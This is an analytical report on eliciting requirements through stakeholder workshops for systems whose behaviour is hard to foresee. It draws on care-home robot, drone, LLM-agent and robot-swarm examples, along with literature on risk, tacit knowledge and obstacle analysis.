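# Whether stakeholder workshops can elicit requirements for systems with unforeseeable behaviour

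## What a requirement is, and what it means not to foresee behaviour

A stakeholder workshop is a meeting at which engineers, companies or public bodies ask people with an interest in a new system what it must and must not do. Such workshops are part of requirements engineering, the branch of engineering that turns needs into statements a builder can work from. Related methods outside this field include value sensitive design, which starts from moral values such as privacy; responsible innovation, in which researchers consider consequences while they can still change course; and citizen panels, whose members are drawn from the public by lot. All of these methods rely on the assumption that someone in the room, user or engineer, can say roughly what the finished system will do. That assumption worked well enough for payroll software, but it is less reliable for systems that learn from data,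 for robot swarms (large groups of simple robots that act together) and for general-purpose AI, which often surprises its own developers.

We need to settle what counts as a requirement, and in what sense a system's behaviour is unforeseeable, before asking whether a workshop can elicit requirements for such systems.

### Requirements and the people they come from

The international standard for the field, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), defines a requirement as a specific, precise and unambiguous statement of a need, with its constraints and conditions. In this report, a requirement is a checkable statement, agreed before or during development, of what a system must do, must not do or must be like. "The car shall drive safely" does not qualify, because two inspectors could watch the same journey and disagree about whether the car drove safely. *Grand Challenges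 in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that does qualify: fewer than one accident per million hours of operation, in daylight, on major highways.

A requirement that can be checked may still take a very long time to check. If accidents happen independently and at a steady rate, a developer would need about three million hours of accident-free driving to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below the limit. (At exactly the limit, the chance of going that long without an accident is e⁻³, or about 5 per cent.) A hundred cars running day and night would take almost three and a half years to log those hours. Leahy and colleagues raise the same objection, without this calculation, when they point out that collecting the data would mean putting unverified vehicles on the road for a long time. Engineers therefore derive smaller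 requirements for the sensors, the actuators and the control system, and check those. This works as long as they understand how the parts together produce the behaviour of the whole system.

Elicitation means drawing requirements out of people, documents and observation. A stakeholder is anyone who uses, runs, pays for or is affected by a system, including people who never chose to use it. In the ISO/IEC/IEEE standard, stakeholders include anyone with a right, share, claim or interest in the system, even regulators and the people who dispose of it, but the definition of elicitation mentions only the needs of customers and end users. A patient in a wheelchair who meets a delivery robot in a hospital corridor has an interest in the robot but is neither its customer nor its user, so a literal reading of that definition would exclude the patient from elicitation.

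Requirements also describe the problem rather than the solution, and this matters a great deal when behaviour is unknown. Textbooks teach engineers to describe the two separately, and a University of Toronto chapter calls this the first key insight of the field. The computer scientist Pamela Zave, who developed the idea with Michael Jackson in a 1997 paper, goes further and says that for requirements, the environment is "the only thing". In the University of Waterloo's summary for students, *Terminology*, the environment is the part of the real world relevant to the project, and the machine is what the project will build and connect to it. Knowledge of the environment (K) and a specification of the machine (S) must together imply the requirement (R), which logicians write K, S ⊢ R.

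The requirement that a hospital bed can always get through the corridor describes the corridor. A nurse can state it without knowing what the robot will do, and it stays meaningful whatever the robot does. But showing that the robot satisfies it takes both domain knowledge (K) and a specification (S), and unforeseeable behaviour means that one of them is incomplete.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

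People say "we can't know what it will do" about quite different situations. The oldest useful distinction between them comes from an economics book, Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for cases where someone knows the distribution of outcomes across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to group, where a person has only judgement to go on. An insurer can price only risk. Knight also briefly mentioned occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected that they can hardly be called errors of judgement.

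In technology policy, *Uncertainty and environmental learning* (Wynne, 1992) and *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding, and Practising, the Precautionary Principle* (Wynne, 2019) distinguish risk, uncertainty and ignorance. Under risk, both the effects and their odds are known. Under uncertainty, the effects are known but the odds are not. Under ignorance, some key effects are unknown, and nobody knows the right questions to ask. For a delivery robot, the failure rate of a battery already used in ten thousand other machines is a risk. How often patients will trip over the robot is uncertain, because people can foresee the falls but have no figures for them. Ignorance covers the effects that nobody has thought of.

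Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, arranges the same terms by how confident people are about the possible outcomes and, separately, about their probabilities. This adds a fourth condition, ambiguity, in which people disagree about what counts as harm and may still disagree after the event. Stirling also insists that the scheme sorts people's confidence in what they know, not the world itself, so two experts can in good faith place the same system in different categories.

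The standard example of ignorance is the ozone layer. According to Wynne, risk assessors approved CFCs, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, in the 1960s without knowing that the gases would drift to the stratosphere or how they would react there. In 1985 British scientists reported the ozone hole. NASA's satellites had missed it because the software treated readings that low as false data. But the UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts that Molina and Rowland had worked out how CFCs destroy ozone by the 1970s. The ignorance of the 1960s had therefore become something closer to uncertainty well before the hole appeared, although the size of the loss still surprised people. An effect should be called unforeseeable only as of a particular date.

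Ignorance poses a problem for people writing requirements that risk and uncertainty do not. Wynne quotes an exchange from a public meeting in London in 2001, in which a government commission on biotechnology asked the chair of the committee that advised on releases of genetically modified organisms whether people could reasonably worry about "unknown unknowns". "Which unknowns?" the chair asked. The commission answered that the point was that nobody could specify them in advance, and that people had only their experience of other technologies to go on. The chair replied that scientists have to be specific. Wynne offers this as proof that senior scientists do not understand the problem. I think the chair was partly right, because nobody can check a requirement that a product have no unknown effects. But the chair did not address the method in the commission's reply, which was to reason from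 what similar technologies had done.

Stirling argues that a wider circle of people might foresee more, and notes that early warnings about ozone depletion, mad cow disease and hormone-disrupting chemicals all came from outside formal risk assessment. This is good evidence that formal assessment misses things, but weaker evidence for workshops, because *Social Control of Technological Risks* credits the ozone and hormone-disruption discoveries to working scientists, who had data, a laboratory and years to work on the problem. Stirling's main argument for public engagement under ignorance, however, is that the choice of a technical path is political, because societies lock themselves into one path and lose the others. The public therefore has a claim to that choice whether or not it can predict anything.

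### Where the surprises come from

Behaviour that nobody described beforehand has at least five sources, and testing reaches some of them much better than others.

One source of unforeseeable behaviour is interaction among parts. Each part does what its designer intended, but the whole system does something that no part does alone, which engineers call emergent behaviour. Testing can help a lot, since the parts exist and developers can run them together in simulation before the public meets them, but there are too many combinations of conditions to test them all. Forty yes-or-no conditions (door open or shut, battery low or full, lift busy or free) combine in 2⁴⁰ ways, about a trillion, which would take roughly 35,000 years to test at one per second. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, list this explosion of combinations among the reasons why developers cannot predict the conditions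 their systems will meet. Developers therefore test a sample and hope it includes at least some of the harmful combinations.

Learning from data is a different source of unforeseeable behaviour. A learning system takes its rules from examples, so no engineer wrote its behaviour down and nobody can simply read it from the code. If the developer stops the learning before release, tests on new examples will reveal a good deal about how the system behaves. If it keeps learning in use, it is no longer quite the system that passed the tests, and Leahy and colleagues conclude that verification has to continue as it changes.

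Behaviour can also be unforeseeable because a system works in open surroundings. On an assembly line, the factory controls everything a robot can encounter, so engineers can predict all of its behaviour, but nobody has that control over a street or a hospital. Leahy and colleagues find unknown unknowns especially where a system works in a setting it was not designed for, where the setting changes, and where the system itself changes the setting. A trial on the actual site will expose much of the mismatch between the design and the site, but it cannot include objects that do not exist yet.

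Users also adapt to a system. Harel and colleagues suggest that people may keep further away from a robot than they would from another pedestrian, or may take liberties with it, and that some will systematically probe it for weaknesses. A pilot will catch quick adjustments, but slow ones take months and depend on what everybody else is doing. For example, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, drivers whose cars use less fuel respond by driving more, which can undo up to a third of the saving. The article says such responses are likely to matter most for general capabilities open to many uses, and it lists artificial intelligence among the most extreme cases.

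Growth in scale is the source of unforeseen behaviour that a small trial misses almost by definition. A trial with one delivery robot won't show that forty of them queue for the same two lifts. A simulation can show the queue if the modeller thought to include the lifts. Otherwise the developer can only add robots a few at a time and watch, which is sensible but means observing the behaviour rather than foreseeing it.

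Unforeseeable behaviour is behaviour that neither the participants nor the developers could have described given what was known at the time. If the developer knew about the behaviour and didn't mention it, or could have discovered it with a week of testing on the site, it was merely unforeseen. A good part of what workshops miss is unforeseen in this sense. For example, Harel and colleagues ask whether a valet-parking robot would notice a child forgotten in the back seat or a pet asleep under the car, and they could think of these cases without a robot to observe. Developers who don't ask such questions have failed to use their imagination. This failure is common and has remedies, and the resulting behaviour should not be called unforeseeable.

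### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained in 1980 why waiting to learn more about a technology makes it harder to control. In a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he observes that people can control a technology in its early stages but know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow. For example, a hospital that has not yet bought delivery robots can ask for anything it likes. Three years later it knows where they get stuck, but it has already sold the trolleys, moved the porters to other jobs and rewritten the pharmacy's timetable around the robots. Webb's *Responsible Research and Innovation in System Design* asks robotics students at Edinburgh how the dilemma applies to their own design process.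 A requirements workshop usually takes place early, when participants have the most influence over the system but know the least about its consequences.

Genus and Stirling complain that people cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they read the rest of his work. They report that he recommended keeping several options open, preferring technologies in which people can discover and correct a mistake quickly, and choosing the option with low fixed costs where the cost of a remedy is unknown. A specification can include all of this without any forecast. However, Collingridge never said how to determine in advance who the affected parties are, and every workshop organiser faces this problem.

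The dilemma is also less absolute than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews four decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds that many new technologies were controlled reasonably well because they did harm in familiar ways. A new engine, for example, still burns fuel and emits pollutants that chemists understand. The hardest cases were those, like ozone depletion, where the harm came about in a previously unknown way. The article concludes that a new causal mechanism predicts trouble better than a new technology does. Its evidence is a set of famous cases sorted by one author's judgement, so the claim is a good working hypothesis rather than a measured result. If it holds, people who have experienced familiar harms know something useful about a machine they have never seen.

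### Matching a concern to a failure

The same distinction between a harm and how it comes about allows a fair test of the concerns people raised beforehand. A concern can match a later failure at three levels: the harm (what suffered), the mechanism (how the system caused it) and the trigger (what set it off).

Suppose a hospital's delivery robot stops in a corridor and a bed cannot get past. The harm is the blocked corridor. The mechanism is the software's rule that the robot should wait for help from a remote operator when in doubt. The trigger is the wireless network failure that kept the help from coming. Now imagine four remarks from a workshop a year earlier.

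| Remark at the workshop | Harm | Mechanism | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse: "A bed must always be able to get past it." | Match | No | No |
| Porter: "It'll stand there waiting for some call centre, with beds queuing behind it." | Match | Match | No |
| Network technician: "The wireless drops out near the lifts." | No | No | Match |
| Visitor: "It will film the patients." | No | No | No |

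Without the levels, the result depends on what the scorer chooses to count as a match. If a match on harm is enough, nearly every failure will count as foreseen, since "it will get in the way" covers most of what a robot can do wrong in a corridor. Hardly any will count if the scorer requires the trigger. The levels also call for different responses. A tester can act on the technician's remark by switching off the network and observing the robot. A designer can act on the porter's by changing the robot's behaviour, for example by making it pull over to the wall before it waits. The nurse's remark is the vaguest about the robot, but even without foreseeing remote operators, the nurse gave enough for a requirement that limits the outcome, such as that the robot must never leave less than a bed's width free for more than a minute.

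Adoption is a separate question. A concern is adopted if it becomes a binding requirement that changes the design or the conditions of use. A remark that is only recorded in the minutes has not been adopted, however accurate it was. If the hospital ignored the porter, the hospital is at fault for the blocked corridor, which is then only weak evidence against workshops.

Any comparison that starts from failures is also lopsided. If the hospital adopts the nurse's requirement and it works, no bed gets stuck and there is no incident to match with the remark, so accident records undercount the concerns that did the most good. They also omit false alarms. If nothing comes of the visitor's worry about filming, it will not appear in any accident report, although it may have taken up as much of the afternoon as the porter's worry.

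## How a requirements workshop works and where it stops

The organisers of a requirements workshop choose the participants, describe the system, prompt people with scenarios or prototypes, and record their concerns. Analysts then turn the record into requirements and check these for conflicts and gaps. The result depends on the decisions made at each step. For example, the porter who predicted that a delivery robot would stand waiting for "some call centre" could do so only because somebody had invited the porter and mentioned the call centre. Knowledge is lost at every step, often for reasons unrelated to the system's unpredictability.

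A care home might want a robot to remind a resident to take her medicine. The robot would drive up to her, speak, and detect when she opens her pill dispenser. Before buying it, the manager would hold a workshop.

### Choosing people and describing the robot

*A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements* (Carter, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2017) gives an unusually full account of a workshop about a small reconnaissance drone. The participants were two commanders who plan reconnaissance missions, two of the drone's designers and an analyst. Carter and colleagues also recommend inviting operators and maintenance technicians, but they list neither among the participants. Nobody represented the people on the ground, although the commanders included collateral damage among the outcomes they could not accept.

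The care home could easily make a similar choice. The manager, a nurse and the supplier's engineer can cover doses, staffing and batteries between them, but all three go home at six. Only the resident and the night carer know what the resident does at night, and if neither attends, the meeting will lack that knowledge however well it is run.

In the drone workshop, everyone first agreed on a short description of the mission and the drone. This keeps people from arguing about different machines, but it leaves out most of what the designers know, and for a learning system the omissions can matter more than the description. For example, a care robot could be described accurately as "The robot reminds the resident to take her medicine" or as "the robot decides when to remind her, and learns from how fast she responds". Either description fits on a slide, but they lead to very different discussions.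 An engineer trained to describe the problem rather than the solution may well choose the first, which doesn't tell participants that the robot learns, the fact about the solution they most need.

### What people know but do not say

Once people agree on what they are discussing, the analysts start prompting them. Carter and colleagues suggest asking what someone would do in a particular situation, such as the drone losing some of its functions mid-mission. In the care home, the analysts might ask, "It's nine o'clock, the robot speaks, and she says yes and goes back to the television. What happens now?" Sutcliffe and Sawyer (2013), in *Requirements Elicitation*, recommend scenarios and prototypes because a concrete case makes it harder for two people to use the same words for different things.

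People still leave a great deal unsaid. Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues, in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering*, point out that people do this in everyday conversation, and that it works only while both sides share an understanding of what they leave out. An analyst from a software company and a night carer don't share that understanding. Requirements engineers use "tacit knowledge" for what a customer knows but does not pass on to the analyst. *Unknown knowns*, the abstract of a panel discussion on the subject, lists four reasons for this: people may hold something back for their own advantage, fail to see that it matters, be unable to put it into words, or not realise that they know it.

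Gervasi and colleagues sort knowledge by who has it. The care home could supply an example of each kind.

| Kind | Who has the knowledge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known known | The customer, who has told the analyst | She takes one tablet a day. |
| Known unknown | The customer; the analyst suspects so and can ask | How do the carers remind her now? |
| Unknown known | The customer; the analyst has no idea that it exists | She lies awake at three most nights. |
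| Unknown unknown | Neither of them | The home's insurer has rules about robots in bedrooms. |

Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016), in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, report real examples of relevant information going unmentioned. An art historian who wanted software to help attribute paintings to artists did not mention that many of the relevant photographs existed only on paper. The analyst found out by asking whether the files were .jpg or .tiff. Another customer spent an interview discussing the functions and safety of a smart lift, but neither the customer nor the analyst thought of certification.

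Many people know that lifts need certificates, so this "unknown unknown" was unknown only to the two people in the interview. Requirements engineers often use the term in this weak sense. *U2F* (Ye and Liu, 2025) defines it to include things that the usual methods fail to bring up and exclude things that nobody could know. By the stricter standard of whether anyone could have described it at the time, the lift certificate was merely unforeseen, and a third person in the room might have mentioned it.

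Ferrari and colleagues ran 34 simulated interviews, with 18 people playing customers, and collected 232 remarks the analyst found ambiguous. Asking about the confusion often brought out something useful. It revealed something neither side had known beforehand in 16 per cent of cases with software engineers and 12 per cent with experts from other fields. One analyst conducted every interview and the team classified its own material, so they rightly warn against generalising from the percentages. Misunderstandings that the analyst doesn't notice are more worrying, because nobody asks about them.

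Sutcliffe and Sawyer rate the potential of workshops as "limited", both for knowledge that people have but don't state and for knowledge that nobody in the room has. They rate open-ended interviews higher, along with observation, which can reveal things by chance if the observer stays long enough. Someone who sat in the care home's corridor after midnight would soon learn that the resident lies awake. But these ratings are two experts' judgement, and in a second version of the table, at the end of their slides, they rate workshops more favourably and make the result depend on how many people attend and who they are. *Known and unknown requirements in healthcare* (Sutcliffe, Sawyer and colleagues, 2018) cites a review of elicitation studies that found, on limited evidence, no technique better than a semi-structured interview.

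The same team met a harder limit when they set out to build software that could detect early dementia from the way people use a computer. They held workshops with clinicians and neuroscientists to find out which signs the software should look for. The task in the first workshop was too difficult for the experts, so the team had to simplify it. The experts eventually agreed on some signs, such as opening several wrong folders before finding the right document. But nobody could tell the team how much computer use normally varies, within one person and between people, and without knowing this the software cannot distinguish a symptom from normal variation. The team discovered the size of this problem when they analysed their first recordings.

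Sutcliffe and colleagues admit that they might have anticipated this, though few long-term studies of ordinary computer use existed. They doubt that more experts would have made a radical difference. They recommend treating elicitation in unfamiliar fields as a series of experiments, in which engineers build a prototype, collect data and then revise the requirements. This is only one project, but the reasoning seems sound, because a workshop can collect and combine what people know, and in this case someone first had to do the research.

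### From notes to requirements

After the meeting, someone has to make sense of the notes. Carter and colleagues found that records of such discussions contain a vast amount of information that is hard to use as it stands. Condensing it will also change it. For example, "She doesn't like being fussed over at night" can become "the robot should be unobtrusive", which omits the time of day and gives a tester nothing to check.

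For the drone, the analysts listed the outcomes the commanders could not accept, then the situations that could lead to them, and then the commands that people or software could give. For each command, they asked whether it could do harm if nobody gave it, if somebody did, if it came at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasted too long or stopped too soon. They then turned the answers into constraints. For an armed drone, one constraint would be that nobody may give the command to fire while friendly forces are in the target area.

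Carter and colleagues expect the analysts to think of many of the dangerous situations on their own. The final requirements therefore mix what the participants foresaw with what the analysts added later. To judge how much the participants foresaw, a reader also needs the original notes.

Obstacle analysis is a different way to turn wishes into requirements. Because first drafts are too optimistic, analysts take each goal in turn and ask what could prevent it. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, in *Integrating Exception Handling in Goal Models*, call missing requirements a major source of software failure and trace many of them to people not anticipating what could go wrong.

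van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, make the question precise. Let G be the goal and Dom the available knowledge of the domain. A condition O is an obstacle to G if it passes two tests:

1. O, Dom ⊢ ¬G. If O happens, the goal fails.
2. O, Dom ⊬ false. Nothing in the available knowledge rules O out.

A list of obstacles O₁ to Oₙ is complete if avoiding all of them guarantees the goal, that is, if ¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ, Dom ⊢ G.

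Van Lamsweerde and Letier illustrate completeness with an example based on a real aircraft incident. Reverse thrust should be available whenever the plane is moving along the runway. The software detects this from the turning of the wheels, so the designers assume that the wheels turn whenever the plane moves along the runway. That assumption could fail because the wheels are not out, the wheels are blocked, or the plane is aquaplaning (sliding on a film of water). This list of obstacles is complete if the wheels always turn when none of the three is present, but somebody has to know whether that is true of aeroplanes. They conclude that completeness is always relative to what people know about the domain. Checking the list mathematically would not reveal a fourth obstacle that no one has heard of.

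### A reminder at 3 a.m.

The care home's first goal is that the resident takes her tablet at nine every morning. Workshop participants ask what could prevent this, and each answer leads to a requirement.

| What could prevent it | Who might think of it | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| She says yes and goes back to the television. | Daughter | The robot repeats the prompt every ten minutes until she opens the dispenser. |
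| The doctor changed the prescription yesterday. | Nurse | The robot prompts only for medicines that a nurse has confirmed that day. |
| The robot's battery is flat. | Engineer | A separate alarm calls a carer if the dispenser stays shut for 24 hours. |
| She is out in the garden at nine. | Resident | She takes one tablet each day, at an hour that the robot chooses. |

The last row relaxes the goal, one of the solutions van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend when a goal is too ideal. The nurse has confirmed that the hour doesn't matter for this tablet, so everybody is content. The engineers let the robot try different hours and learn which one gets the quickest response.

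She takes about six minutes to open the dispenser at 9 a.m. but forty seconds at 3 a.m., because she is lying awake with nothing else to do. Within a few weeks, the robot is waking her or keeping her awake every night.

None of the listed obstacles has occurred. A longer list would not have helped, because the first condition in the definition of an obstacle is that it prevents the goal, and the 3 a.m. prompt does not. The resident still takes one tablet a day, faster than ever. Even a provably complete list would guarantee only that she takes her tablet.

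Van Lamsweerde and Letier treat obstacle analysis as a special case of a wider analysis of conditions that bring several goals into conflict. That wider analysis could find the clash between the tablet and her sleep, but only if somebody had already written down her sleep as a goal. The drone team's question about commands given at the wrong time might also have led an analyst to ask when a correct reminder could do harm. That too would have required the list of unacceptable outcomes to include something like lost sleep or a fall in the dark.

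The workshop would have recorded this concern if someone had asked when the resident wants to be left alone. She or the night carer could have answered that she wakes around three and usually falls asleep again if nobody talks to her. From this answer, an analyst can write a requirement that the robot must not prompt her between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. unless a nurse has scheduled a dose for those hours. Anyone can check the robot's log to see whether it met the requirement. The carer can give this answer without knowing that the robot learns, so the concern identifies the harm in the later failure but not the mechanism that caused it.

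The night rule covers only the night. The robot may next learn that the resident responds fastest when she is on the telephone to her daughter, because she wants it to go away. A rule about telephone calls would deal with that, but mealtimes and visits to the bathroom might need rules too. The more freedom the robot has, the more of her life somebody needs to ask about, and the resident may reasonably feel that a pill reminder doesn't justify so much questioning. The care home could also give the robot less freedom, for instance by letting it choose only times between eight and eleven in the morning.

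The 3 a.m. prompt may have been foreseeable. The engineer knew that the robot would look for the hour with the fastest response, and the carer knew that the resident lay awake at three. Either could have predicted the behaviour had they known what the other knew. A workshop is one of the few occasions on which they might have exchanged this knowledge, and the fuller description of the robot would have given them a reason to do so.

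### Checking for conflicts and gaps

The night rule makes the requirements contradict each other. The robot must repeat its prompt every ten minutes until the resident opens the dispenser, and must keep quiet after ten in the evening. A careful reader will spot this in a list of five requirements, but probably not in a list of fifty.

Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, use software to find such problems in normative requirements, which come from social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. In one example, a robot should open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed. Lawyers, philosophers and doctors write such rules as "when this happens, then do that", in a restricted language close to English. The software looks for rules that always conflict, conflict only in certain situations, or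 merely repeat others. It can also test whether the rules are too strict for the system to do its job, or loose enough to permit something people are worried about.

Translation into this language loses the common-sense relations between terms. One of Feng and colleagues' rules requires a device to mute its notifications when the battery is low, and another requires it to warn the user when the battery is low. A person sees the contradiction at once, but the checking software treats the two actions as unrelated symbols. The team therefore asked a language model to suggest how the terms in nine existing sets of rules were related. The experts accepted 53 of its 103 suggestions, and these exposed 13 problems that the software had previously missed.

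The team also compared unguided with guided elicitation. In the guided version, people went through the system's capabilities one by one and considered which principles applied to each. For instance, if a robot can meet a patient, respect for the patient's autonomy suggests that it should explain what is about to happen. Two pairs of people worked on two systems, a smartphone app that tracks the symptoms of lung disease and a robot that helps people with dementia at home.

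| Method | Pair | System | Requirements | Problems in the final set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance, checking by hand | Philosopher and psychologist | Symptom app | 19 | None |
| Guidance, checking by hand | Lawyer and doctor | Dementia robot | 57 | 24 conflicts, 12 redundancies |
| Guidance and automatic checks | Lawyer and doctor | Symptom app | 28 | None |
| Guidance and automatic checks | Philosopher and psychologist | Dementia robot | 26 | None |

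The 57 requirements were too many to validate by hand, and the software later found 36 problems in them. (Feng and colleagues give the total as 34, but their figures add up to 36.) Using the automatic checks removed the problems but took at least twice as much time.

The first two rows differ in the people and the system as well as the method, so they don't establish that guidance triples the number of requirements people think of. The lawyer and the doctor wrote more requirements than the other pair in both of their sessions, so some of the difference may be that lawyers and doctors write a lot of rules. For the symptom app, the count was 19 without guidance and 28 with guidance and automatic checks, but different people did the work. The experiment had only two pairs of participants, all of them co-authors of the paper, so it is best read as a demonstration. It shows convincingly that a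 thorough method can produce more requirements than its users can check.

The counts also cannot show whether the guided pairs foresaw more of what would go wrong, because nobody compared the requirements with the later behaviour of the app or the robot. The test for loose rules cannot show this either, because it only checks whether the rules permit a particular behaviour that somebody has already named as a concern. If a participant enters "the robot wakes her at night", the software will report that the care home's original rules allow it, but the software doesn't check for concerns that nobody has entered.

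### Pretrained models and AI agents

So far the care home's robot can only speak a few set phrases, and everybody in the workshop can roughly picture what it does. That changes if the supplier adds a pretrained model, such as a large language model, which a developer trained on a huge amount of general data before anyone adapted it to a particular product. The resident can then ask the robot anything, and it will usually answer.

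*A Conceptual Framework for Requirements Engineering of Pretrained-Model-Enabled Systems* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) argues that workshops and interviews rely on participants understanding what the system can do, and that with pretrained models they rarely do. People may overestimate a model's abilities or underestimate its limits. A nurse who hears the robot answer one question about drug interactions fluently may assume it will get the next one right, and so never ask for a requirement that it refer such questions to a pharmacist. It is just as easy to underestimate what the robot can do. A daughter who thinks it reads from a script will not ask what it says when her mother wants to skip a tablet.

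The supplier may not be able to correct them. Jin and colleagues note that a model's documentation may describe strong performance on answering questions without mentioning how the model handles medical jargon. Small changes in an input's wording can change the answer, and each update to the model can change its behaviour unexpectedly. The description that everyone agreed on in March may be wrong by June, even though no one at the care home has changed the robot.

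They propose showing participants a dashboard of the model's abilities and limits during the workshop, so that people can revise their wishes as they learn. The idea is sensible, but they have not tested it. It would probably help with the nurse's mistake, since somebody has measured how often such models get medical questions wrong. But they would compile the dashboard largely from existing documentation, so it can include only what someone has already discovered.

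AI agents, in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools, add the question of what the system may do without asking. Research on agents has rarely dealt with requirements. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 355 papers and found only 26 that dealt with requirements, the fewest for any stage of development, while 126 dealt only with testing.

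One of the 26 follows a company's chatbot for personnel questions from interviews to prototype. The researchers interviewed six employees and held a two-day workshop with five AI experts. Employees worried about unreliable answers, and this worry became a requirement that the chatbot cite its sources and decline to answer when it lacks the information. The requirement is easy to trace back to the worry, but Ge and colleagues point out that no comparison shows how complete the list of requirements was, or whether another method would have found more. Some security concerns also became requirements, but the prototype did not yet include the matching safeguards.

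Another paper starts from what people stand to lose, much as the drone team did. Its authors consider an agent that manages calendars. They identify the people it affects, including those who never use it, and ask what each of them values. They then turn these values into rules. To protect privacy, the agent must not put unrelated private information in its emails, and to keep communication timely, it must notify everyone after changing a meeting. Neither rule requires predicting how the agent will do its work. The authors have checked the rules in a small formal model, but have not yet tried the method with developers or in real workplaces.

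Ge and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the field as a whole. Most of the 26 papers include an evaluation, often of whether an agent obeys a rule the researchers supplied, but such a test cannot show whether a more important rule was left out. Systematic comparisons of elicitation methods remain scarce. In a useful comparison, researchers would give many groups the same agent, assign each group an elicitation method at random, and count how many of the agent's later failures each group's requirements had covered.

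## Robot swarms: workshops on behaviour that emerges from interaction

The care home's single robot surprised people because it had learned something. A swarm can surprise people even if none of its robots learns anything and all of them follow their instructions perfectly. This makes swarms hard to address in workshops, since a participant can understand one robot completely and still have no idea what fifty will do.

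### How simple rules produce group behaviour

Hunt and Hauert (2020), in *A checklist for safe robot swarms*, imagine a hundred small floating robots, which they call bubblebots, looking for pollution in an enclosed harbour. Each robot tests the water around it, shows the reading as a coloured light and shares it with the robots nearby. They don't specify the robots' rules, but two rules are enough to show the idea:

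1. If another robot is closer than five metres, move away from it.
2. Otherwise, if a neighbour reports dirtier water than yours, move towards it.

If solvent leaks into the water near a slipway, the nearest robots get higher readings, their neighbours move towards them, and the neighbours' neighbours follow. Soon a patch of coloured lights surrounds the slipway. No robot has a map or gives orders, and neither rule is about finding the source of a leak.

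The same rules can also cause trouble, because people launch boats from slipways. Hunt and Hauert warn that the robots could damage boats if they all collect in one place. *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* (Winfield, Swana and colleagues, 2025) discusses the same scenario and calls such a pile a "robot-berg", after the lumps of fat that block sewers. Both papers suggest programming the robots to keep apart. A hundred robots that stay five metres from each other need a patch of water about fifty metres across, which is safer for the boats but shows only roughly where the leak is. At one metre apart, they would fit into a patch about ten metres across, but it would be where the rowers want to launch. The rowers know as much as the engineers do about which distance to choose.

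The robots also need working motors to keep apart. Hunt and Hauert would have a faulty robot turn itself off, which is sensible for one robot. But robots without power drift, and the wind may push them all into the same corner of the harbour. Hunt and Hauert's checklist rightly asks about harm from single robots and harm from the swarm in separate questions, though a measure that prevents one kind of harm can cause the other.

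Winfield and colleagues point out that in most engineered systems an emergent property is a bug. The engineers of a lift give each part a job and use those jobs to predict what the lift will do. If it does something else, their reasoning was wrong somewhere, and the argument that the lift is safe may be wrong too. In a swarm, no part has the job of finding the leak. Engineers want that behaviour to emerge, because a group without a leader can carry on when some of its robots fail. Workshop participants therefore can't rule out all emergent behaviour, since the swarm would then do nothing useful. They have to decide which emergent behaviour they want and which to prevent.

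### The Bristol workshops

In *Mutual Shaping in Swarm Robotics* (2020), Carrillo-Zapata, Milner and colleagues asked 37 people in three lines of work what they would want from a swarm. They used mutual shaping, in which developers teach users about a technology and users tell developers what it should be.

| Field | Participants | What the researchers described |
|---|---|---|
| Fire and rescue | 23 firefighters and other staff from two British services and one Spanish one, in three focus groups | Swarms that gather information in a burning building, show exits or relay messages, put out a building fire, or put out a wildfire |
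| Storage | Eight interviews, in settings from a charity shop to the space industry | A box that sorts stock, keeps track of it and hands items out on request |
| Bridge inspection | Six engineers and inspectors from two companies, in two focus groups | Swarms that photograph a bridge to build a 3D model, or crawl over it looking for damage |

Every session began with what the participants do at work, what tools they use and what makes the job difficult. The researchers then explained swarm robotics and presented the scenarios they had written. In the discussion that followed, the researchers raised trust, autonomy, the choice between a swarm and a single robot, and people's concerns. Participants could also suggest scenarios, and the firefighters proposed a flock of drones that would blow smoke out of a building with their propellers.

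Only the fire study used questionnaires, asking the same questions before and after the session. The number of people who thought that "many" robots would be most useful rose from three to ten, and the number who were very or extremely likely to accept help from robots rose from 18 to 22. Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues count these changes as a success for mutual shaping. Some of the change may be politeness towards the hosts, although the participants weren't merely agreeable, since fewer of them chose putting out fires as a task for robots after the session. It was the only task to lose support. A bigger problem is that the questions measure how much people want robots, and a firefighter can become keener on swarms without getting better at foreseeing what they will do.

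The participants made sensible requests. Firefighters wanted robots that are quick to learn and maintain, work every time, give short and relevant information, and keep timestamped records for later investigations. Most preferred robots that act partly on their own while people make the decisions, in part because a robot might open a window and feed the fire with fresh air. Participants in all three fields also wanted to keep the work that depends on judgement, which the researchers call "the art of the profession". Charity shop participants would let robots sort donations but not price them, and bridge inspectors wanted to keep tapping concrete with a hammer to listen for hollow spots.

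### Which requests are about the swarm

Most of these requests would suit a single robot or other kinds of machine. We can identify the ones that constrain collective behaviour by asking whether each request means the same thing for fifty robots as it does for one.

| Request or worry | Would it apply to one robot? | What it adds for a swarm |
|---|---|---|
| It must be reliable and easy to maintain. | Yes | Nothing about how the robots interact |
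| It must keep timestamped records. | Yes | A way to reconstruct group behaviour afterwards |
| People must make the decisions. | Yes | Control over single actions, but not over patterns |
| It must not get in the way of firefighters or casualties. | Yes, but a person can step over one robot | A limit on where robots may gather |
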